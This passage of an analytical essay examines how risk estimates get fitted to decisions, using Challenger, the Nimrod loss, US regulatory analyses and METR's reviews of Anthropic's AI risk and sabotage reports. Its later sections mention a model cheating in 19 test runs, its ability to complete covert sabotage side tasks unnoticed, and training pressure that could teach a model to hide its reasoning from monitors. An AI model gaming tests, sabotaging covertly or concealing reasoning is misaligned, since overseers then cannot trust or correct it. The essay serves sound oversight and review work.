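| Comparison across incentives | Estimates by several developers for the same test case, such as one openly available model |
| Losses beyond reported risk | Forecast upper bounds for frequent events, such as successful bypasses of safeguards each month, and the later counts |
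| Unexplained adjustment | The figure that the agreed method produced, before anyone chose the final number or label |

Having developers assess shared test cases would come closest to the study of shared loans. Each developer could assess the same openly available model with the method it uses for its own systems. If a company rated a competitor's model as dangerous and its own equally capable and equally protected model as safe, it would have to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, since developers know their own systems better. But that explanation would be less convincing if each of ten developers rated its own system safer than the other nine did.

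Forecasts of frequent events would produce results soonest. Suppose a developer states an upper bound each month and is 95% confident that the number of successful bypasses will stay under it. Over two years, the number should exceed the bound about once. If the months are independent, five or more breaches would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A reviewer could also check whether breaches cluster around major releases, as the banks' breaches clustered when the banks were short of capital. The developer would have to look for bypasses equally hard throughout, because a developer that stops looking will record no breaches. Anthropic, for example, had logging turned off on its contractor platforms while its filters there were off.

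To make unexplained adjustments detectable, the developer would need to save its calculated figure before discussing the final rating. A reviewer could then see an override in either direction. Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August was an upward adjustment of this kind, but one case can't establish a pattern. After 30 or 40 cases, a reviewer could see whether the company also overrode its method when the calculated risk was inconveniently high.

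Developers would adapt to any of these tests once they knew about them. An author who expects someone to count values near a limit can aim for half the limit, and the bunching will vanish. The German banks did not change their old estimates but were optimistic about new borrowers, where a change was harder to see. Developers could do the same by renaming a harm or redesigning a method between reports, so that each estimate had no earlier one to compare it with. A reporting standard would therefore need to require developers who change a definition to recalculate the previous estimate under the new one.

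## What inquiries, files and interviews reveal

When there are too few estimates for a statistical test, an investigator can still find out how someone produced a particular estimate. Working papers show what evidence the authors had and how they used it, and interviews can reveal figures missing from the report. Public inquiries opened such files after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and of a British military aircraft. Economists who worked for American regulators have described what their agencies did with regulatory impact analyses.

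### A probability that had to be high

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

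NASA had evidence from earlier flights. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought it reasonable to leave out the early failures of new designs, which gave 1 in 50, and accepted that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. These adjustments reduce the estimate about fourfold, and reaching 1 in 100,000 would require reducing it by another factor of about a thousand.

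NASA officials argued that Ullian's rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An agency can reasonably require a crewed vehicle to be very safe, but the requirement is not evidence that the vehicle meets it. A number derived from a requirement is a clear sign of fitting, because no test of the vehicle could have changed it.

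Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes even clearer evidence of fitting. NASA needed a risk analysis because a shuttle was going to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set this record aside and assumed that a booster would fail only once in 1,000 or 10,000 launches. In the Air Force's view, the study had gathered failure data, disregarded it and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". Analysts can honestly disagree about how far old rockets resemble new ones, but direction from a sponsor suggests that the estimate was fitted.

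Managers had some reason to distrust this kind of analysis. According to Jones, an earlier analysis had given the Apollo moon programme less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm" and ended the work, and Apollo then succeeded.

In a later account, Feynman (1987) also describes asking to meet some of the engineers who worked on the shuttle's main engines, without their managers. Managers came anyway, with a thick presentation prepared overnight, so he had three engineers and one manager separately write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it and, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000.

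In his appendix, Feynman gives four other estimates of the risk for the same engines. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at the NASA centre in charge of the engines at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. The two groups of engineers differed widely, so it would be too simple to conclude that engineers are honest and managers are not. Those with more to lose from a high estimate mostly gave lower ones, as the banks short of capital did, though four opinions are too few to establish a pattern.

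### Warnings counted as evidence of safety

NASA's managers could keep believing in a very low risk partly because they reinterpreted signs of trouble. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights, in one case a third of the way through a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the rings were not designed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

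NASA loosened its tests for the main engines in stages. At first, it would certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. It then applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. For one set of turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. This removed the twofold margin, and about two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond the limit had cracks. Finally, NASA stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that broke completely, so by its definition no engine had failed.

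Feynman accepted that the last change might be sound, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. But the evidence was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades. A reviewer who sees only the final rule would miss the problem, but could find it by comparing each version, in order, with the test results that came before it. A new rule deserves more suspicion if it appears just after a result that would have failed under the old one.

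The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C). The temperature was 29°F (−2°C). NASA officials called the advice appalling and told them to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Jones writes that NASA's launch process required quantitative data, not engineering concerns, to cancel a flight. The engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe. Nobody had asked for comparable data to support the risk estimate of 1 in 100,000, so the procedure itself required stronger evidence for a warning than for a reassuring estimate.

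### How far off the estimates were

The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, or once in about 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%.

Before Challenger, however, the flight record could not have settled the argument. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, which was almost certain if the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, but also 79% likely if it was 1 in 100. Anyone checking in 1985 whether management's figure was credible would have learned much more from the file on the Galileo study than from the flights.

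After two decades of later flights and a second accident, NASA knew enough to estimate the risk of the early flights again. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compare the new estimate with those that analysts made over the years.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| Contractor's engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
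| Second contractor, making more use of failure data, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's first in-house probabilistic analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's full models, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

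A collectSPACE news report gives slightly worse odds of a loss from NASA's 2011 study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On either set of figures, NASA had only about a one-in-ten chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

The engineers' estimate was therefore also too low, by a factor of about eight. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that even a detailed analysis just before Challenger would have been about five times too low, because analysts would have underrated the hazards that the two accidents later revealed. An honest, competent estimate for a new technology can evidently be that far off. The managers' figure was more than 8,000 times too low, and underrating the same hazards cannot account for most of that error.

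The motive is harder to establish. Feynman suggested that NASA wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme, or that its managers sincerely believed their figure. In 1987 he combined the two in a theory that managers had exaggerated the shuttle's merits to Congress and found it easier to sound honest if they didn't hear about the engineers' difficulties. That would be motivated reasoning, and the estimate would still count as fitted.

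The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that mistakes, not misconduct, caused the accident. NASA's staff had followed the rules and gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, a process Vaughan calls the *normalisation of deviance*. This plausibly explains the O-ring decisions, in which each flight made the next look acceptable. It fits the Galileo study less well, because someone there had the failure rate written down and replaced it.

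### The aircraft that was safe anyway

The Nimrod case involves less arithmetic and more neglect. XV230, one of these British patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a government-commissioned inquiry, examined the safety case that the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up for the aircraft. Preparing the safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

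BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. Any unfinished safety case will contain open hazards, and marking them as open is honest. But anyone who declares the whole aircraft safe while hazards are open has in effect closed them without evidence. A reviewer who knows nothing about aircraft can catch this by comparing the conclusion with the hazard list.

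The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence than it feels. If the true risk of fire were 1 in 10,000 per flight, a fleet would still have a 37% chance of making 10,000 flights without one. Aircraft also wear out, so flights from the early years are a poorer guide to the risk in later ones. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the neglect of ageing and "prior assumptions of safety" among many failings in the military's safety cases.

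The assumption shaped how the team looked for evidence. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* discusses the review's description of the work as "archaeological". The team dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for gaps in its safety. A file produced this way can be long and accurate yet record no search that could have found a safety problem.

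It is less clear that the Nimrod safety case was fitted. Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", and an incompetent team could leave hazards unclassified even if it had no preferred conclusion. The direction of the errors would help settle this, because carelessness alone should sometimes make an aircraft look more dangerous than it is, while people who have already decided it is safe will tend to resolve every gap in its favour.

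### Paperwork around a decision

Accident inquiries start from a failure, but critics have also examined analyses of decisions that may have been good. In March 2005 the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which required power plants in the eastern United States to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by 60–70%. The economist Keohane notes that the projected costs were billions of dollars a year and the estimated benefits nearly $100 billion. In the chapter *The Clean Air Interstate Rule's Regulatory Impact Analysis: Advocacy Dressed up as Policy Analysis*, Wagner (2009) argues that the agency used its analysis to promote the rule instead of scrutinising it.

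EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Clean Air Interstate Rule* (2005) is dated March 2005, the month the agency issued the rule. An agency normally publishes its final analysis with its final rule, whenever it did the work, so the date is almost worthless as evidence that the estimates were fitted to the decision. A reviewer needs drafts and correspondence to learn when officials settled the rule's main terms and what the analysts had told them by then.

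Even if Wagner is right, the rule may have been worthwhile. If the EPA estimated benefits of $100 billion a year and costs of $5 billion, it could have overstated the benefits almost twentyfold and they would still have exceeded the costs. But a wide margin only shows that a rule is better than doing nothing. Suppose those estimates were correct, and a stricter version would bring $120 billion in benefits for $10 billion. The stricter version would be better by $15 billion a year, but an analysis of the preferred rule alone would not show this. Failure to analyse alternatives is therefore a sign that the decision came before the analysis.

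Even an honest analysis may have no influence on a decision if the law limits what an agency can consider. *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies* (Williams, 2008) quotes a government audit which found that the Clean Water Act limits the alternatives the EPA may consider. The Clean Air Act forbids the agency to weigh costs when it sets air quality standards, but the EPA still has to prepare cost-benefit analyses of those standards.

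Williams, who had spent more than 25 years as a government economist, much of it at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interviewed senior economists at seven agencies and departments. One said that a small group made the decisions and "everybody else is supposed to do paperwork around those decisions". Another said that the point of a regulatory impact analysis was "just to put a nice neat packaging on it". Most acknowledged some pressure to make the analysis conform to a decision already made, though all of them thought it subtle. One had never seen anyone rewarded for an analysis that suggested less regulation. None thought their decision-makers were corrupt or dishonest.

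In Williams's own case, the FDA was preparing a rule on seafood safety, and its economists found that the costs were about ten times the benefits. A colleague who was writing the rule told Williams that it was mainly meant to stop Congress from moving the seafood programme to another department. One Friday, managers told Williams not to come back to work without agreeing to change the numbers. Williams gave in. The office in charge of the rule dictated lower costs, and Williams managed only to keep the economists' best estimate in the document, labelled as an upper bound. For the benefits, managers turned to two scientists, one about to retire and one from another agency who did not know the details of the rule. They estimated that the rule would prevent half of all illnesses from seafood, but it did not.

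The published analysis contained a cost range and an expert judgement, both ordinary and respectable. The earlier draft would have shown that the top of the range had once been the best estimate. Asking why the agency chose those two experts would probably have exposed the problem with their judgement.

These interviews can't show how common such episodes are. Williams did not choose the economists at random and kept most of their answers confidential, and the publisher, the Mercatus Center, is generally sceptical of regulation. The economists also had a reason to say that nobody listened to them. On a scale of one to ten, they rated their influence at about 5 on average and thought it should be about 7.5. Officials gave a more favourable account when Congress's audit office reviewed 20 analyses in 1998, in a review that Williams reproduces. They said that ten had helped to identify the most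 cost-effective approach, two had served to defend or document a decision, and one had played no role. But officials also have a reason to say that they used the analysis.

Most of the interviewed economists who did not report pressure worked where a statute, not just a presidential order, required the agency to consider their analysis. This suggests that pressure depends partly on how easily managers can do without an honest analysis.

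### Does arguing for safety cause the bias?

The Nimrod team had to argue that its aircraft was safe, and some engineers think this kind of task is itself to blame. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the main charge of Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer and the best-known critic of safety cases, as *confirmation bias*, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached. The bias may also affect reviewers. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. The abstract of *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) states that researchers have shown a safety case free of the bias to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

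Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject part of this criticism. They say some critics wrongly assume that developers write safety cases only at the end of development, when they can no longer influence the design. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work, so the lack of proof for safety cases is not a reason to prefer an equally unproven alternative.

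Peter Ladkin, another participant in the mailing-list thread, asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), added that a system can be acceptably safe even if the argument for it has many gaps. An engineer in the same thread observed that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to regulators who require safety cases. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the format, and the engineer saw no systematic bias. But that is one person's impression, and if the companies write a single document for both audiences, the comparison can't show what they would have written under different instructions.

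The experiment on coding errors among World Bank applicants slightly supports Leveson's argument, since it suggests that people may check expected results less carefully than surprising ones. Someone writing a safety case knows which result to expect, but so does someone writing any other kind of risk assessment for a company that wants to release a product.

AI developers can write either a safety case or a risk report. Haddon-Cave would probably prefer the second name, since he recommended that the military rename its safety cases "Risk Cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. A risk report also has a practical advantage, because its writer can conclude that the risk is high and still complete the task. Anthropic's August report, for example, raised the misalignment rating and was no less complete as a result.

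Other cases give little reason to think a neutral format does much to prevent fitted estimates. A regulatory impact analysis looks neutral because it must count costs as well as benefits, but the FDA's managers dictated both. The Galileo study was meant to assess risk, but NASA overrode its data. A neutral title may even make matters worse if readers trust the author more than they would an open advocate.

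A safety case with a numerical limit is also easier to refute than a report that rates a risk as "very low" without defining the term. In the form Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer states a limit and has to overcome a presumption that the system is unsafe. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite presumption, that it was safe to fly. A risk report may encourage somewhat less one-sided drafting, but neither format's advantage is large enough to make up for an author with a strong preference and no opponent.

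NASA's flight software shows how adversarial testing can help. After the developers had tested their code, an independent group tested it again as if it were a sceptical customer, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman reported only about six such errors in the programme's history and found no sign that standards had slipped. Software is easier to test repeatedly than a rocket, so this record isn't entirely due to the independent group. But the developers and testers worked in the same programme, and under the same pressure to fly, as the people who had persuaded themselves that the O-rings were safe enough.

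### Files opened after a failure

Investigators read the Challenger and Nimrod files because people had died. The Clean Air Interstate Rule was large and controversial, and the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air After the CAIR Decision* recounts that a federal court struck it down in July 2008 and modified that decision in December. Hardly anyone studies the safety cases of aircraft that retire without an accident. If most of those safety cases also contain many open hazards, the open hazards in the Nimrod file are weak evidence that anyone fitted its conclusion to a decision already made.

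Knowing the outcome also changes how an investigator reads a document. NASA had issued waivers allowing flights despite the O-ring problem, and the presidential commission interpreted these as decisions to ignore a launch constraint. Vaughan found that they were routine decisions based on formal risk assessments. According to Jones's summary, Vaughan thought that hindsight and lack of time had biased the commission towards material and witnesses that put the blame on middle managers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. That may be true, but Haddon-Cave knew which of the many hazards to look for. According to the terms of reference quoted in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, the government had also asked the review to assess who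 was responsible, and an inquiry with that task is likely to find someone responsible.

Feynman partly addressed this problem by examining parts of the shuttle that had not failed. The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but he asked whether an investigation as thorough as the one into the boosters would find similar weaknesses in them. He did find them, in the loosened rules for cracked turbine blades. He found no such decline in the software, so the pattern was not just something that a reader expecting the worst would see in any NASA file.

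The engines flew for another 25 years and caused neither of the shuttle's two losses. That record doesn't show that management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, because even at the engineers' 1 in 200, there was about a 51% chance that the engines would get through all 135 flights without causing a loss.

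## What outside reviews of frontier AI risk reports have found

A few outsiders have reviewed AI developers' risk reports and safety cases, sometimes with access to private material. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done much of this work. It reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025, a second sabotage report in March 2026, and the section on automated research from Anthropic's February risk report in May. Each time, METR agreed with the company's overall rating but criticised the argument for it. The May review is the most relevant to whether a risk estimate was fitted to a decision already made, because Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on one small survey and METR could examine how the company ran it.

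### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research well enough to be dangerous. The company focused on AI research, the field it understands best, as an early warning for other sciences. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's usual tests that they no longer showed the limits of its abilities. So Anthropic asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

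METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recounts that eleven participants thought the model was unlikely to meet Anthropic's threshold, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five by direct message and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

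The lowest answer staff could choose in Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR criticised this option in May because it covers everything from 0% to 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous no. The survey could therefore show that staff did not expect the model to qualify, but it could not support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

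Contacting only the five who gave worrying answers builds asymmetric scrutiny into the procedure, because it can lower the count of yeses but can't raise it. Suppose four of the 16 respondents believe that the model qualifies and twelve don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, three of them by mistake. If the company contacts those six, it corrects the three mistaken answers and ends up with three yeses. It never talks to the person who meant yes and ticked no. Contacting everyone would have given the right count, which is four.

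The follow-ups might also have pressured people, who may find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than on a form. In March METR was very uncertain how much this mattered. By May it had seen Anthropic's summaries of the exchanges, but not the exchanges themselves, and wrote that it had no reason to expect strong pressure.

METR also learned from its further questions that one of the five never said whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic had miscounted this person's answer as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well have been right about the misunderstanding, but the person still had not answered the question. METR's more accurate version was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The correction hardly changes the numbers, but METR, a careful reviewer with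 private access, had itself passed on the error in March, when it wrote that all five people changed their answers to negative ones.

The survey's wording may also have influenced staff's answers. At the top, Anthropic neutrally told staff that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, but it labelled the table containing the crucial question as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic's risk report also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which made it seem that staff had ruled out slightly more than they had. METR rated each of these issues, and the small number of respondents, as minor.

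Even perfect answers to Anthropic's question would have left a gap in its argument. Anthropic asked whether AI could completely replace a researcher, but METR pointed out that research would still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before areas such as dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably true but wanted to see the case for it.

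### Is this evidence of fitting?

The one-sided follow-ups, the miscounted answer, the table's label and the missing word all favour the lower rating. As with the Nimrod, carelessness alone should sometimes have favoured a higher one. But four flaws are a small sample, and the same people probably made all these choices for the same survey. METR was also looking for weaknesses in a reassuring argument, so it was more likely to notice flaws that made the argument look too strong.

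METR did come across an error that probably overstated risk. Anthropic's sabotage report had described Opus 4.6 as much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's covert abilities, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

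Anthropic was also fairly open about the survey. It published the five original answers in the *system card*, the technical document that accompanies a new model, and it told METR about the missing answer. Someone trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to do either. Openness is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because a person who sincerely thinks that five colleagues misunderstood the question has no reason to hide their answers.

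Anthropic also had less motive to give a low rating than it might appear. Under the policy then in force, a model that crossed this limit needed an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had mitigated them. According to Anthropic's policy log, the company had already promised to write sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Declaring the limit crossed would have been awkward, but Anthropic had already done much of the extra work.

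None of this proves that Anthropic fitted its estimate. The survey could have come from a company that wanted a low rating, or from a busy team that wrote a rough questionnaire and then tried to clear up some odd answers.

### Agreement that rests on later evidence

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research in the key fields, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any of those fields. Anthropic's private evidence, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards lower risk but was not enough by itself.

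Public use is far more informative about an ability than about a rare catastrophe, because an ability should show up often. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can replace junior researchers, and a 10% chance that such a model would go unnoticed through months of public use. If nobody notices the ability in that time, the first estimate falls to about 2%.

However, Anthropic could not have used this evidence when it released the model. For a reviewer checking whether an estimate informed a decision, METR's criticism of the original argument therefore matters more than its agreement with the rating.

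The same kind of evidence will not be available for every model. Axios reported that in August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that its staff used heavily and that it did not plan to release. Nobody outside the company can report what such a model does or fails to do, so a reviewer has to rely much more on the developer's own evidence.

METR's three reviews show Anthropic's published evidence giving less support to much the same conclusion.

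| Review | Subject | METR's view of the published evidence | What else supported METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Rigorous enough in total to support the conclusion | Experience with earlier models |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several weak claims, and very little that set an upper bound on the model's abilities | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
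| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Inadequate | METR's own tests, and months of public use |

Anthropic described the risk as "very low" in all three cases, adding in the two sabotage reports that it was not negligible. The May review concerned a different risk, so the table doesn't track one quantity over time. The decline also has an innocent explanation. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and that argument gets harder to make as models improve. An honest analyst would face the same difficulty, but might be expected to raise the estimate or widen its range at some point.

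METR had trouble establishing what would have changed Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked the company to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. In March 2026 it complained that Anthropic had still not specified, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous hidden goals. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways. Without a stated limit, a reader can't tell whether 19 is reassuring or how many would be too many.

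Anthropic's 2025 report also depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. The 2026 report dropped this condition. METR wanted it restored, because without it Anthropic's case against sabotage at other developers would still appear to apply even if the condition no longer held. The 2026 report also cut the list of routes to catastrophe from nine to eight, removing leaks that sabotage the developer itself. METR accepted the remaining eight as sufficient, so this omission looks harmless.

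### What a review changes

Anthropic revised its reports while METR was reviewing them, which improved the published versions but removed evidence of the problems in earlier drafts. An early draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Between two versions of the 2026 sabotage report, METR dropped six minor issues and two significant ones.

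Some of these changes were substantial. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic how much its training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that loses reward for visible bad reasoning may learn to hide it, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer was convenient for Anthropic, and nobody had checked it thoroughly until METR asked. But people often give a quick answer from memory and correct it later, and Anthropic did correct its answer.

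Other revisions improve only the description of the evidence. In May, METR removed two issues from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to mention the missing survey answer and restore the word "modest". METR (2026) had originally treated the miscounted answer as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it rated the presentation sufficient in the updated version, even though the survey was as weak as before. METR reproduces the deleted issues in an appendix, and for both of its 2026 reviews it advises readers to consult the original. For the sabotage report, METR (2026) explains that the first review reflects the document as the company originally submitted it. The first draft is more useful than the final one to a reviewer looking for fitted estimates, as it was with the FDA's seafood rule.

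### A limit that disappeared in February

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 was below the limit that the survey had tested, then replaced that limit two weeks later. The dates come from the company's policy log, and GovAI compares the old and new wording.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Split its automated-research limit in two. AI R&D-4 covered a model able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. AI R&D-5 covered one that could dramatically speed up AI progress |
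| 10 February 2026 | Announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, though this was becoming harder to rule out |
| 24 February 2026 | Replaced both limits with one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year |
| 2 April 2026 | Clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, and not just the productivity of researchers |

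The new threshold was the company's earlier working definition of AI R&D-5, so Anthropic in effect removed the lower of its two thresholds. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job without doubling the pace of progress would have required an affirmative case under the old policy but not under the new one. The April clarification chose the interpretation that is probably harder to meet, since researchers could become twice as productive and still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. The company has since revised the policy again, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

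Anthropic dropped a limit just after almost a third of the staff it surveyed had initially said that a model had crossed it or probably would within months, much as NASA loosened its rules for turbine blades after cracks appeared. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic did not need the change to release Opus 4.6, which it had already judged to be below the old limit. If the change helped with any release, it would have been that of the next, more capable model.

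Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), posted the day the policy came out, that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He argues that the old policy seemed to commit Anthropic to pausing on its own if it could not meet very demanding safety standards, and that such a pause would achieve little while competitors carried on. A survey in early 2026 cannot have prompted an effort that began in 2025, though it might have affected when that effort succeeded.

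The new limit arguably measures the right thing. METR criticized the survey on the grounds that research could speed up dangerously without any researcher being fully replaceable. A limit defined by the speed of progress covers that possibility, which the old AI R&D-4 limit did not. However, a company may not be able to measure a doubling of progress until it is well under way. METR recommended watching earlier signs, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

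### An admission of pressure

In the same post, Karnofsky, who was involved in these reports, writes that Anthropic's risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressures". If the company declared that a model had crossed one of its higher limits, its own policy would require a pause or slowdown, which could be extremely damaging and, he thought, would bring little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. GovAI, which is outside the company, likewise writes that when declaring a limit crossed would be costly, a company has an incentive not to do so, which could give a misleading picture of the risk.

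Karnofsky adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". Both statements suit his position. Strong pressure under the old policy was a reason to adopt the new one, which he designed. Denying that the pressure changed any result protected the company and his own work, since he co-wrote Bowman and colleagues' pilot sabotage report. Still, company insiders rarely volunteer that their risk assessments are under pressure, and the admission is credible because it matches the obvious incentives. The denial is harder to assess, since people often don't notice their own motivated reasoning.

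Karnofsky was also describing different thresholds from the one in the survey. He names AI R&D-5 and CBRN-4, and CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The survey was about AI R&D-4, and crossing it had lighter consequences. Staff might have resisted declaring AI R&D-4 crossed because that would suggest AI R&D-5 was near, but Karnofsky doesn't say so.

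The old policy sometimes led Anthropic to act against its commercial interest. In May 2025 the company turned on stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a well-resourced randomised trial. He thinks the policy worked in that case because the safeguards were demanding but achievable, whereas the standards attached to the higher limits were out of reach. If he is right, a reviewer should be most suspicious of estimates just below limits that would trigger standards the company could not meet.

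Karnofsky's remedy was a new policy under which Anthropic has to publish its risk assessment whatever the result, but no longer implies that it will pause if the risk is too high. He expects this to make it easier to report bad news honestly, and it probably does, but it also makes the estimate matter less. GovAI worries that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though GovAI also thinks an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

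In 2023, METR worked with Karnofsky to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies, so it was not a complete outsider when it later reviewed reports written under one. It still called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that this history did not make it lenient.

### Ratings that went up

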